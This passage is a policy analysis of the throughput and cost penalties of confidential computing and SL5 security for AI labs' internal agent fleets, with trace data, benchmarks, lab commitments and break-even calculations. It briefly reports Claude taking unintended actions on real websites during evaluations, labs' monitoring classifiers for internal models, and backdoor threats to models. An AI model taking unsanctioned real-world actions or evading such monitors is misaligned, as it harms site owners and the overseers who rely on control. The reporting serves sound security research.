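Labs do not publish traffic from their internal research agents, but traffic from coding agents is a reasonable substitute. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues recorded about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code between September 2025 and June 2026. Much of the work was systems research, which involved building software, testing it and analysing the results. The agents took about 357,000 steps, each consisting of one model call and any tool use that followed.

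| Per step | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier context read from the cache | 119,000 tokens | 147,000 tokens |
| New tokens to process | 875 | 6,600 |
| Tokens written | 214 | 520 |
| Time spent generating | 4.9 s | 11.5 s |
| Time spent on tools | 0.1 s | 16.8 s |

The average token counts are calculated from the totals in the trace. A few very large steps raise these averages, such as steps where the server has lost the cache and must reprocess the whole conversation.

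Other traces show the same pattern. *CacheWise* (2026) found that Claude Code sessions had orders of magnitude more turns than those in earlier public datasets. In *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), 84.6–99.5% of the agents' input was already in the cache, a range that includes the 95.7% in TraceLab. The share fell sharply when the server ran short of memory and kept discarding caches that it soon needed again.

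Most cache misses in TraceLab's developer sessions followed a pause in which a person read, thought or typed. The server found 97.5% of the input in its cache when a tool result started the next step, compared with 84.4% when a person did. In a research fleet, agents that work without human replies would avoid those pauses, but long experiments could cause similar ones. Tool calls of over a minute were only 4% of calls but took up 85% of tool time, and a server might discard or move an agent's cache during one of them.

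### Which benchmarks come closest

The headline results for confidential mode come from requests with much longer outputs than a typical agent step. The tests below all used patched software:

| Workload | New tokens read | Tokens written | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent step, median** | 875 | 214 | Not measured |
| MiniMax-M2.7, eight B200s | 1,024 | 256 | 14% |
| **Agent step, average** | 6,600 | 520 | Not measured |
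| MiniMax-M2.7, eight B200s | 4,096 | 1,024 | 3.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, four B200s | 8,000 | 256 | 12.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, eight B200s, no tensor parallelism | 8,000 | 256 | 8.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, B300 server | 8,192 | 1,024 | 1.0–3.6% |

Asad and Grunseid ran all the B200 tests, and NVIDIA ran the B300 test. The tests nearest to an agent step suggest a loss between about 4% and 14%. Adding the 0.8-second delay to the average step's 11.5 seconds of generation makes the step 7% longer and cuts throughput by 6.5%, which is within that range. For a patched fleet of research agents, 7.5% is therefore a better planning figure than 3%, although no published test confirms it.

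None of these tests reproduces an agent's long cached context. The MiniMax and Qwen servers processed their prompts from scratch, while an agent's server reads more than 100,000 tokens from the cache and processes fewer than a thousand new ones. With a long cache, the GPU has to read more data for every token it generates, which gives fixed delays more time to overlap with that work. This could bring the loss below 7.5% if the cache stays in the GPU's memory.

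Memory also limits how many agents a server can handle at once. Suppose eight B300s hold a terabyte of weights, leaving 1.3 TB for caches, and each token of context takes 100 KB. An average agent's cache then occupies about 15 GB, so about 88 agents fit. Agents in TraceLab spent about 41% of each request's time generating, so about 36 of the 88 would be using the GPUs at any moment. That is close to the 32 concurrent requests in many of the benchmarks. The operator could fit more agents by moving idle caches to CPU memory, but confidential mode slows those transfers.

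Splitting prefill and decode between machines could add more overhead than anything in the table. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues noticed that Claude and GPT-5.5 seem to process their own previous output again at the next step. They suspect that these services use separate prefill and decode machines, and that the decode machines fetch the stored context for each step but discard the cache entries for the tokens they generate.

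A confidential fleet with the same design would have to send the whole context through the bounce buffers at every step. At 100 KB per token, the median context is about 12 GB. If there were eight GPUs at each end, each copying an eighth of the context in parallel at the 3.5 to 10 GB/s that Asad and Grunseid measured, the copies would take 0.3 to 0.9 seconds in total, adding 6–17% to the median step's 4.9 seconds. The lab could avoid most of this by running both phases on the same server and sending each agent back to the server that holds its cache.

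Some research workloads would lose more performance than ordinary agent traffic. These include graders and monitors that write one-word verdicts, interpretability tools that run without CUDA graphs, and agents that rely on speculative decoding for urgent work.

### Reinforcement learning and weight updates

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the lab adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. The attempts can run in large batches, and many involve long chains of reasoning. Generating them resembles the benchmarks with 2,048-token answers, in which MiniMax lost about 3–5% at 16 or more concurrent requests.

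The serving copies also need new weights after each round of training. For a terabyte of weights on eight GPUs, the share of time lost, if the server stops during each update, depends on how the lab moves the data:

| Method | Time per update | Loss with an update every 10 minutes | Loss with an update every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal mode, at full copying speed | 2.3 s | 0.4% | 0.06% |
| Confidential mode, best loader | 17 s | 2.8% | 0.5% |
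| Confidential mode, eight threads | 112 s | 19% | 3.1% |

These times are scaled up from Yin and Wang's measurements on a single B300, and the loaders read from storage rather than from a training server. A lab that updates its models every few minutes would need the best loader or a way to load new weights while the old ones are still in use. If the training and serving GPUs belonged to the same confidential group, each GPU could receive its share over encrypted NVLink in about a quarter of a second. For a model that fills a server, the confidential group would have to be larger, such as a Rubin rack. Updating only a small set of added weights would avoid most of the problem.

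Better unpublished evidence may exist. Verma and Drean mention working with the company Workshop Labs to measure post-training of Kimi K2-Thinking, a large open model, in confidential mode on Hopper servers, but their post gives no figures for it.

### One owner and one model

The largest losses come from software that has not been adapted to confidential mode, and a single owner is well placed to adapt it. If a patch reduced the loss from 30% to 7.5%, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs would need about 34,700 fewer extra GPUs to make up for it, saving around $730 million a year at $21,000 per GPU. The same patch would save a cloud customer with 100 GPUs about $730,000 a year, which might not pay for the engineers to write and maintain it.

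A public cloud also can't do this work for its customers. They bring their own models and serving programs, and the provider can't look inside their virtual machines to find a blocked copy. The provider can publish advice and patched software, but each customer has to apply them.

An internal fleet that runs many copies of one model can use the same tested configuration for all of them. Engineers can split the model across as few GPUs as will hold it, record CUDA graphs for the batch sizes they expect, and load the weights once instead of swapping models. They can also test a change on a few servers and measure its effect under nearly identical traffic.

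The lab also controls the demand, so a research fleet with a backlog can keep every server at the load where confidential mode adds the least overhead. A public service has to keep spare capacity for sudden peaks, and its servers run small batches when demand is low. The lab's scheduler can also send grading jobs to one group of servers and long reasoning tasks to another, so that each group suits its traffic.

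This advantage shrinks as the research becomes more varied. Fine-tuned versions, new architectures and interpretability tools each need their own tests.

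## Have AI developers accepted comparable security costs before?

Apple, Google and Meta already run confidential AI services for the public. These services protect users' data rather than the companies' model weights, and the companies' descriptions of them don't include a figure for lost speed. The best evidence on internal overhead comes from OpenAI, which estimates that monitoring its own models takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. That is probably more than confidential mode would need on well-patched servers, but OpenAI accepted this overhead to control its models, not to prevent theft. No developer appears to have announced that its own researchers use its strongest model in confidential mode.

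### Services that protect users' data

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish two uses of confidential inference: hiding users' prompts and answers from the companies that run the model and the servers, and hiding the model's weights and architecture. A system can do both, but each needs its own design. For example, a phone can check that a server is running a published program before sending it a message. That check protects the user but doesn't stop an intruder from copying the weights from another machine.

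Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone, initially on servers with its own chips. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires that a server use personal data only to answer the request. In 2026, Apple extended the service to Google Cloud, where it runs on NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode and Intel processors with TDX. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, these servers handle the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and agents that use tools.

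Of the public services, Apple's service on Google Cloud is the closest in hardware to a hardened NVIDIA fleet. Besides turning on confidential mode, Apple keeps a tamper-evident record of every Google Cloud machine in the service, gives nobody privileged access to running servers, holds keys in a separate confidential virtual machine, and restarts the shared inference software at short intervals. Apple says the system can operate at global scale, but doesn't give the model size, number of servers or loss of speed.

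Google's service runs its Gemini models on TPUs, the company's own AI chips, so the slowdowns measured on NVIDIA GPUs don't apply to it. In its announcement, *Private AI Compute*, Google promises access to its most capable Gemini models. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) mentions millions of queries per second, but that figure is for the company's general serving infrastructure, not the private service.

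Google's staff cannot open a command line on these machines or reach users' data, even in an emergency. An SL5 fleet would have a similar restriction, so the service is some evidence that a large operator can manage without such access. However, Google can presumably look for faults in the same models on its ordinary servers, whereas an SL5 lab would have no unprotected copy of its strongest model to examine.

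Meta has a service that summarises WhatsApp messages and suggests replies. *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes the system behind it, which uses H100 GPUs and AMD processors with SEV-SNP. When a model needs several GPUs, the NVLink traffic between them is unencrypted, as it always is on Hopper in this multi-GPU mode. Meta considers this traffic difficult to intercept because the links are very fast and nobody sells equipment to tap them. It is evaluating hardware with encrypted links, such as Blackwell, but the system described does not yet have the throughput and latency overhead of link encryption.

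According to the same paper, Meta records every release in a log kept by an outside company, Cloudflare, and users' devices won't connect to servers running unlogged code. The log even covers the stored GPU kernels that the serving software uses. Meta still releases a new base image for its virtual machines every week, so a strict approval process for signed software can be fast, at least for routine updates.

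Another of Meta's choices uses more computing power. The server deletes each request's KV cache when the request ends, so a user's device has to send the whole conversation again with every new message. If a conversation has ten exchanges of equal length, the server reads:

with a saved cache: 10 units of text

without one: 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units of text

That is 5.5 times as much input to process, which Meta can accept when most requests are short. The overhead would be far too high for research agents, because a server with no saved cache would have to process about 137 times as many tokens for the median agent step in the TraceLab data. A lab that wants to protect only its weights can avoid this extra processing, because its agents' conversations already belong to the lab.

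Meta also had to find and fix flaws in the protection itself. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports 28 issues, eight of which might have let attackers bypass the system's privacy guarantees. A lab that builds its own confidential fleet should expect to pay for similar audits and repairs as well as extra GPUs.

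### When confidentiality sells a product

All three companies can present the cost of these services as necessary for a feature. WhatsApp, for instance, promises that only the participants can read a conversation, and Meta would break that promise if it offered AI summaries on ordinary servers.

Business customers also choose between AI developers partly on privacy. Anthropic requires companies that use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to let it keep their data for 30 days, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI responded to such requirements with a system that looks for misuse across related requests without showing their contents to its staff. OpenAI said in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that customers had asked for predictable protection, but the announcement does not mention confidential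 computing.

OpenAI may use confidential computing later. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the company's Private Stack team, lists it and attestation among the possible tools, but calls the field an open area of exploration (Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*). *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes a longer-term OpenAI plan to encrypt ChatGPT messages so that even the company cannot read them.

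Anthropic's retention rule has a different kind of cost, because the company probably loses some customers who cannot let a supplier store their data. In return, it can detect misuse that is only visible across many requests. A developer may therefore give up sales for safety, though this example concerns misuse and makes the service less private.

Protecting weights can also help a developer earn revenue from models that run outside its own servers. NVIDIA has published a design that lets a customer run a developer's model on the customer's premises while the developer keeps exclusive control of the weights. Without that protection, a developer might refuse to supply the model. The Canadian developer Cohere sells a related service, Model Vault Encrypted, which runs inference in a confidential virtual machine, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*.

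| System | Status | What it protects | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | In use since 2024, extended to Google Cloud in 2026 | Users' data | Apple chips; NVIDIA GPUs with Intel TDX |
| Google Private AI Compute | In use since 2025 | Users' data | Google TPUs with AMD processors |
| Meta Private Processing | In use | Users' data | NVIDIA H100s with AMD SEV-SNP |
| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | Sold to customers | Prompts and weights | GPUs with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP |
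| NVIDIA's on-premises design | Published design | Customers' data and developers' weights | NVIDIA GPUs |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design | Published design | Users' data, weights or both | Any suitable accelerator |

Existing confidential AI services show that companies can operate them at scale, but they are weak evidence of how much slowdown a lab would accept to protect its weights internally. When a lab runs its strongest model only for its own researchers, added security lowers the risk of theft, but this benefit is hard to measure and brings in no new customers or revenue.

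In *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI called for six security measures, including confidential computing on AI chips. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*, the chips would prove their identity cryptographically, and the model weights would stay encrypted until they were loaded.

The public signs of follow-up are indirect. OpenAI has advertised for a *Hardware Platform Security Architect* to work with hardware partners on its "trusted computing and cryptographic requirements". According to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, the research systems OpenAI described in 2024 use role-based permissions, separated networks and managed storage for passwords and keys. These measures limit who can reach the weights, but they don't encrypt the weights while a model is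 running.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to

Anthropic's security promises have become less binding in one important respect. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. The 2026 version separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

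Anthropic's policy recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for automated research when models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or when AI doubles the pace of AI progress. This recommendation applies to almost exactly the kind of fleet that an SL5 facility would protect. RAND's benchmarks already include confidential computing at SL4.

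Anthropic does not commit to reaching that level alone. On its own, it plans to complete ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, and test its models and safeguards. It has also made commitments that depend on competitors doing the same.

Some controls on internal access are already in place. Anthropic's 2025 report on the ASL-3 Standard, the company's current level of protection, lists limits on outgoing data, two-person approval, and controls on software changes and staff devices. These resemble parts of the SL5 draft, but Anthropic designed them to stop non-state attackers.

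Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists the more ambitious work as public goals rather than firm commitments. Missing one would "reflect poorly" on the company, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a paper by the AI policy research organisation GovAI.

In February 2026, Anthropic listed as a possible goal a study of whether it could use confidential computing throughout the development of its models, according to its *Previous goals*. In April, it chose two other projects instead: a small imitation of a research environment under extreme security, and a way to verify which model had produced an output. The public roadmap leaves out some sensitive details, so Anthropic may be working on confidential computing without announcing it.

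In May, Anthropic delayed the first phase of its secure-environment project by four and a half months to concentrate on more immediate security improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October, its staff had built prototypes and run workloads in them to test the loss of productivity, but had put off most work on physical security. Anthropic now plans to run inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future".

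The company has not published how much the prototypes reduced productivity, although a preliminary analysis of costs was one of the project's original aims. Even rough figures would be valuable, because there are no other measurements of how much SL5-style isolation slows a frontier lab's staff.

Anthropic thinks its models could automate the work of large research teams as early as the start of 2027, but it is targeting July 2027 for its broad list of security improvements. It expects to complete most of its goals before automation arrives.

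OpenAI has tightened its internal rules, mainly to contain its own models. Its 2026 post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* requires stronger isolation for any program that runs code written by a model, and more separation between risky work and the internet. The post does not mention confidential computing, encrypted links between GPUs or a RAND security level, but unlike many safety policies, it explicitly covers models that OpenAI is still training and testing.

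| Commitment or plan | Earlier position | Position in late 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: adequate security before training or deploying dangerous models | Commitment regardless of competitors (2025) | Company plans, with SL4 as a recommendation for the industry | Loosened |
| Anthropic: isolated networks | Doubtful within one to two years (May 2026) | Prototypes built and isolated inference planned | Strengthened |
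| Anthropic: confidential computing for all model development | Possible feasibility study (February 2026) | Not among the public goals | Not taken up |
| OpenAI: monitoring of internal models | Focused on the highest-risk work | All reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for its more capable models | Strengthened |
| OpenAI: confidential computing on AI chips | Call to the industry (2024) | No announced deployment found | Unclear |

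### What the labs gave up in their own research

OpenAI's new rules followed an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that an upcoming OpenAI model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI first stopped running its strongest models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. When it published the post in August 2026, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many other jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems.

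OpenAI described the result as "great cost and delays to frontier research". The cost of a two-week pause can be compared with that of confidential mode. If a lab's computing power quadruples every year, a permanent throughput loss that puts it 14 days behind is:

1 − 4^(−14 ÷ 365) ≈ 5.2%

This is between the 3% and 7.5% that patched servers might lose in confidential mode. The comparison overstates what OpenAI gave up in those two weeks, because much of its other research continued, but it also leaves out the longer delays to the work that stayed on hold.

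The monitoring cost is a closer match, because it continues for as long as the models run. Small classifiers check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. For a fleet of 100,000 GPUs under full monitoring, the requirements would be:

| Measure | Extra GPUs |
|---|---|
| Monitoring at 20% of the monitored computing power | 20,000 |
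| Confidential mode with a 7.5% throughput loss | 8,108 |
| Both, with the monitors also in confidential mode | 29,730 |

OpenAI's 20% figure is an estimate, and the company says it varies greatly between workloads. Even so, it shows that a frontier lab will accept a double-digit compute overhead for something that doesn't directly bring in customers. So the overhead of confidential mode on well-patched servers is not obviously too high for a lab to consider. A 30% throughput loss would be harder to justify, because offsetting it would take more than twice as many extra GPUs as the monitoring does.

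Anthropic has paused internal work too. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks while it built a new monitoring classifier. Most of the training resumed, but some of the riskiest environments stayed closed until staff could review them or install a newer classifier.

In October 2026, Anthropic went further and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* describes the cases behind this decision, in which Claude, the company's AI model, took unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic suspended access even though it judged the harm minimal. Tests that depend on the live web had to wait or use a substitute, so Anthropic lost access as well as speed.

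The December 2026 case involved knowledge rather than computing power. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the two companies said they had restricted access to weaknesses their models had found and were adding safeguards to stop the models from helping people develop new attacks. The US National Security Agency had reportedly asked them to pause the research (Digg, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*), but the statement announced no pause. Restricting access to findings disrupts a developer's work much less than halting the research.

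These cases are evidence against the view that labs will adopt only security measures they can sell to customers. But the measures were easier to justify than weight protection. The labs were responding to behaviour or abilities they had already observed, whereas a lab has to protect its weights before it knows whether anyone will succeed in stealing them. Several of the measures were also temporary, and the lab could lift them one workload at a time.

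Monitoring also has indirect commercial value, because a lab that cannot show that its model behaves safely may have to delay the release. Encrypting the weights of a model that only employees use gives no such benefit. Anthropic's planned isolated inference systems will therefore be a better test of whether a developer will accept such burdens for security, especially if the company uses them for everyday research on its strongest models and keeps them after learning how they affect productivity.

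## Would competing labs accept these costs for their internal research fleets?

A lab has good reason to turn on confidential mode on well-patched servers if it can buy the extra GPUs and the protection makes theft noticeably less likely. It has less reason to adopt the full SL5 package alone, because it would bear the whole cost while much of the benefit would go to others. Both conclusions depend on how likely a theft is and how much damage it would do, and no published source appears to give figures for either.

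### The case that the cost is small

Firms that sell confidential computing argue that labs no longer have to choose between security and speed. NVIDIA, for example, tells customers they can secure their AI workloads "without compromising on performance". On patched servers, NVIDIA's tests and those of Asad and Grunseid mostly showed performance losses of a few percent for long answers.

The cost of security also looks small next to the value of a frontier model. With a 7.5% throughput loss, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs would need about $170 million a year of extra hardware. If the theft of a model cost its developer $10 billion, that would be almost 60 times the yearly hardware cost.

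Labs do adopt internal security measures that barely slow them down. While building a system to check which model produced an output, Anthropic (2026) began signing all its internal token traffic. The signatures have already caught one harmless fault.

The vendors' figures leave out slower software releases and repairs, and they apply only to servers with the right patches. Comparing the $170 million cost with the model's $10 billion value is also misleading, because the lab gains only the reduction in its expected loss from theft. If confidential mode lowered the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point, it would be worth $100 million to this lab, less than it costs.

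### The case that labs will refuse without outside pressure

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo argues that market forces will not produce enough security. One reason is that an AI company suffers only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises its systems. If a foreign state plants a backdoor in a model and saves it for a war, the company's peacetime profits don't change. The other reason is that a company that invests heavily in security will fall behind rivals that don't.

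Google's policies support this argument. Google DeepMind (2025) called the security of frontier models "a collective-action problem". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends SL4 for a model that could fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a cost similar to the team's. It also says that the whole field must adopt this level, and that such security may have "substantial innovation costs".

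Anthropic also recommends roughly SL4 but has not committed to meeting it unilaterally. It argues that if one developer paused to add protections while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

Google's framework also allows the company to accept less than the recommended security level if its security matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models. This makes some sense because protecting one model does little good if a thief can easily steal an equally capable one elsewhere. But in a race, every lab could use its rivals' weak security to justify its own.

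Google recommends only SL3 for models that speed up AI research without fully automating it. It expects the speed-up to come from models combined with other tools and workflows, so someone who stole only the weights would gain less. This argument weakens as models need less support from the systems around them.

Nevo's prediction may still be too pessimistic. OpenAI and Anthropic have already accepted large costs to monitor their models and to pause risky training. A lab would also bear much of the harm from sabotage itself. Thiergart argues that rivals would have strong reasons to sabotage each other's systems as AI research becomes automated, and that the victim might never catch up. Some of the defences against theft also make sabotage harder.

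### The case for preparing now and deciding later

The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the draft standard, aims by 2028 or 2029 to give labs the option of working under SL5 rules, but doesn't ask them to do so today. It wants labs to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. IST, the think tank that hosts the project, puts the activation time at three to six months.

Nevo also favours creating the option first, and points out that developing security tools does not in itself slow AI progress. The main difference is who would lead. Nevo proposes a national programme run from the White House, while the Task Force works mostly with security staff from the labs and their suppliers.

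The draft by Thiergart and colleagues focuses on preparations a lab can't rush, such as secure buildings, hardware purchases and staff vetting. Chips have the longest lead times. New security features take years to develop, so a lab has to approach the manufacturer while the chip is still being designed.

Confidential mode itself needs much less preparation. A lab has to patch its serving software, set up attestation and key management, and test the result under real traffic. It could do this on a small part of its fleet and leave the rest in normal mode.

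Timing is the weak point of this strategy. IST thinks that, unless something changes, labs will probably automate their AI research, the draft's main use case, before they reach SL5. Anthropic estimates that this automation could happen as soon as early 2027, at least a year before the Task Force's target.

Even a six-month wait for SL5 to take effect is long in this industry, because a lab whose computing power quadruples every year would double it in that time.

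Labs may also disagree about when to start. One of Anthropic's two conditions for recommending SL4 is a dramatic speed-up in AI progress. In July 2026, the company clarified that this condition would not be met if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but other factors kept the overall pace constant. A lab that waited for this condition might not start until well after its model had become worth stealing.

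### A break-even calculation

A simple model can test these arguments. A lab that considers only its own interests should accept a security measure if:

value of lost research time < drop in the chance of theft × lab's loss from a theft

The break-even point is therefore:

break-even drop in the chance of theft = value of lost research time ÷ lab's loss from a theft

The first case uses these assumptions:

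- The lab has 100,000 GPUs and loses 7.5% of its throughput in confidential mode.
- It can buy enough extra GPUs to avoid any delay, at $170 million a year.
- A theft would do $20 billion of harm, of which the lab would bear half.

break-even drop = $170 million ÷ $10 billion = 1.7 percentage points a year

If the lab thinks it has a 10% chance of losing its weights in a given year, confidential mode has to reduce that chance to 8.3% or less.

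If compute is the binding limit and the lab can't buy more GPUs, its results arrive about 21 days late, assuming its computing power quadruples every year. If getting a year's results one day sooner is worth $20 million to the lab, about three and a half times the fleet's daily running cost, the delay costs $420 million and the break-even drop rises to 4.2 points.

Suppose $15 million of that $20 million comes from staying ahead of competitors. If they all accept the same slowdown, nobody loses ground, and each day of delay costs the lab only $5 million. The break-even drop shrinks to about 1.1 points. If a competitor, perhaps in another country, didn't accept the slowdown, some of the $15 million cost would return.

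**Theft mostly harms others.** If the lab bears only a tenth of the $20 billion loss, its own loss falls to $2 billion and every break-even point rises fivefold.

The table gives the required drop in percentage points a year for the three throughput losses used in the fleet estimates:

| Situation | 3% loss | 7.5% loss | 30% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab can buy GPUs | 0.7 | 1.7 | 9.0 |
| Compute is the binding limit | 1.6 | 4.2 | 18.8 |
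| Compute is the binding limit, rivals also adopt | 0.4 | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| Lab can buy GPUs, theft mostly harms others | 3.3 | 8.5 | 45 |
| Compute is the binding limit, theft mostly harms others | 8.0 | 21 | 94 |

If the yearly chance of theft is 10%, no measure can reduce it by more than ten percentage points. A lab that is short of GPUs and runs unpatched software should therefore refuse confidential mode, even if it would bear half the harm from a theft. Patching the software first would do more to change that decision than any argument about the danger of theft.

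The bottom row quantifies Nevo's point about harm to others. A lab that counted only its own losses would need a drop of 21 points to justify giving up 7.5% of its throughput, but a drop of 2.1 points would be enough if it counted everyone's losses.

Rivals' choices also affect how much the protection achieves. Suppose two labs have equally good models, and a foreign state needs only one of them. If only one lab improves its security, the state can steal from the other. The protected lab keeps its own model safe but still has to compete with a state that has an equivalent one. If both labs adopt the measure, each loses less of its competitive position and gets more protection.

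### The same test for the full SL5 package

Suppose a theft would cause a $20 billion loss, half of it borne by the lab, and SL5 would cut the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 2%. That reduction in risk would be worth $800 million a year to the lab and $1.6 billion a year to everyone combined, including the lab.

If SL5 adds two-week software reviews and four extra hours per repair to a 7.5% encryption loss, a lab would lose about 10.4% of its throughput in total. For a lab that can't buy more GPUs, this means a 29-day delay, worth $580 million.

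The lab would also need a secure building. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, though a lab would spend much of that on an ordinary data centre anyway. If security added $2 billion to the price and the building lasted five years, that would be another $400 million a year.

total cost: $580 million + $400 million = $980 million a year

benefit to the lab: 8% × $10 billion = $800 million a year

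benefit to everyone: 8% × $20 billion = $1,600 million a year

In this example, the lab would turn down a measure whose benefit to society exceeds its cost. The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the chance of theft without SL5 were 15% and SL5 still removed four-fifths of it, the lab's own benefit would be $1.2 billion and it should accept.

On the same numbers, preparing early can make sense even when running at SL5 doesn't. Suppose the yearly chance of theft is only 2% until the lab comes close to automating its research. Until then, SL5 would save the lab about $160 million a year and cost it $580 million in lost time, so waiting to run at SL5 is cheaper.

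Once the chance rises to 10%, the lab wants protection quickly. If an unprepared lab needs two and a half years to reach SL5 and a prepared one needs six months, preparation adds two years of protection. After subtracting the lost research time, those two years are worth $440 million to the lab and about $2 billion to everyone, not counting the building. A lab that considers only its own interests would therefore prepare less than society wants.

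This calculation assumes that a day's research has a fixed value. That value would probably rise as AI took over more of the work, and so would the harm from theft. If both doubled, the decision about lost time would not change. If the value of staying ahead grew faster than the harm from theft, a lab that had promised to activate SL5 later would find the promise harder to keep.

### How much protection confidential mode buys

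Everything above depends on how far a measure lowers the chance of theft. Confidential mode blocks some routes to a model and leaves others open:

| Threat | What confidential mode does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder controls the host software | Stops the intruder from reading the model in CPU or GPU memory | A flaw in the CPU's trusted environment could expose the GPU too |
| An attacker can touch the server | Encrypts data on the cables and links | Sophisticated attacks on the chips themselves |
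| An intruder changes the network between GPUs | Encrypts traffic on Blackwell's NVLink | The lab has no signed proof of how the switches route it |
| Someone uses a stolen login | Nothing, if the login is valid | The intruder can use the model |
| A spy wants research ideas | Little, if the ideas are also in documents or staff's heads | Staff vetting and control of documents |

Because Blackwell's isolation depends on the CPU's trusted environment, an attacker who breaks into that environment may also reach the weights on the GPU. Researchers have published hardware attacks on the trusted environments of widely used CPUs, some of which require physical access to the server.

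To close these gaps, Thiergart and colleagues want an AI chip to control access to its own memory and to resist tampering wherever it holds unencrypted data, for example by erasing that data when it detects an intrusion. They cite Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that leaves the CPU out of the trusted area.

Another gap affects models that need several GPUs. On a B300 server, a host program called Fabric Manager sets up the switches before a confidential virtual machine starts. According to Yin and Wang, the virtual machine can verify its own CPU protection, the GPUs' mode and identity, and the apparent health of the links, but not the Fabric Manager program, its settings or the switches' routing tables.

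NVLink encryption should limit the damage, because an intruder who redirected the traffic would still need the keys to read it. But the intruder might be able to disrupt the service, and the lab has to trust host software that confidential computing is meant to exclude from the trusted area. Yin and Wang suggest signing the routing information and running Fabric Manager in a virtual machine that supports attestation.

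Confidential mode also doesn't stop someone with a login from misusing the model. attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through an outside contractor's access. They didn't need the weights to use it. Research ideas can be even harder to protect because, as Thiergart notes, a valuable one may take only a few lines of code.

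Confidential mode can still be worth using as one layer of security despite these gaps. Suppose that intruders who control the host software account for three percentage points of the lab's 10% yearly risk of theft, and that confidential mode stops four-fifths of their attempts. The yearly risk would then fall by 2.4 points. That would justify a 7.5% throughput loss if the lab can buy more GPUs to make up for it, but not if the lab can't get more compute.

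Some attackers would try another route. If half of those who are stopped succeed elsewhere, the drop shrinks to 1.2 points, and confidential mode is no longer worth a 7.5% loss unless rivals also adopt it. It would still be worth a 3% loss for a lab that can buy GPUs. The layer is worth more if the remaining routes are difficult, such as bribing an employee or entering a guarded building.

Most labs probably still have easier security gaps to close. In 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were between SL2 and SL3, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at about SL3. These estimates support Anthropic's decision to work on a long list of ordinary improvements before its more ambitious projects. In October 2026, the company added the physical security of its data centres and the security of the platforms it runs on to that list, because it is building more data centres and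 running more servers directly.

### What could change the choice

Government money could reverse the lab's decision in the SL5 example. If a government paid the $400 million a year for secure construction, the lab's cost would fall to $580 million, below its $800 million benefit. Nevo proposes that the US government start with small pilot facilities for inference, which could also house models in an emergency if they turn out to need protection after training. Later, the government would own full-scale facilities and run them in partnership with companies, much like the US national laboratories.

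Thiergart suggests rewarding secure labs with cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations. These could be worth more than cash to a lab that can't expand for lack of electricity. A fleet of 100,000 GPUs needs only about 9 more megawatts to make up a 7.5% throughput loss, provided the lab can get the extra chips.

A legal requirement would remove much of the disadvantage of going first, because domestic rivals would face the same costs. The US federal government has no such requirement for internal fleets. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to share models with the government before release, but it expressly rules out mandatory licensing or approval, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm. In a statement reported by PBS, the White House said overseeing all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

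Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a stricter approach, in which governments would require large developers to protect their model weights, inference systems and internal development against both outsiders and insiders. The rules would cover companies whose models take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, if they also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

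Under the framework, the security programme would be "scaled to the consequences of compromise", but the security section doesn't name a RAND level, so a regulator could accept a programme without confidential computing. To change how labs secure their research fleets, a law would have to specify the kind of attacker they must withstand and cover models used only internally.

Agreements among labs could achieve some of the same effect without a law. Anthropic has already made conditional promises:

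- If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can contain catastrophic risks, it will match their overall level of protection and delay its own models if necessary.
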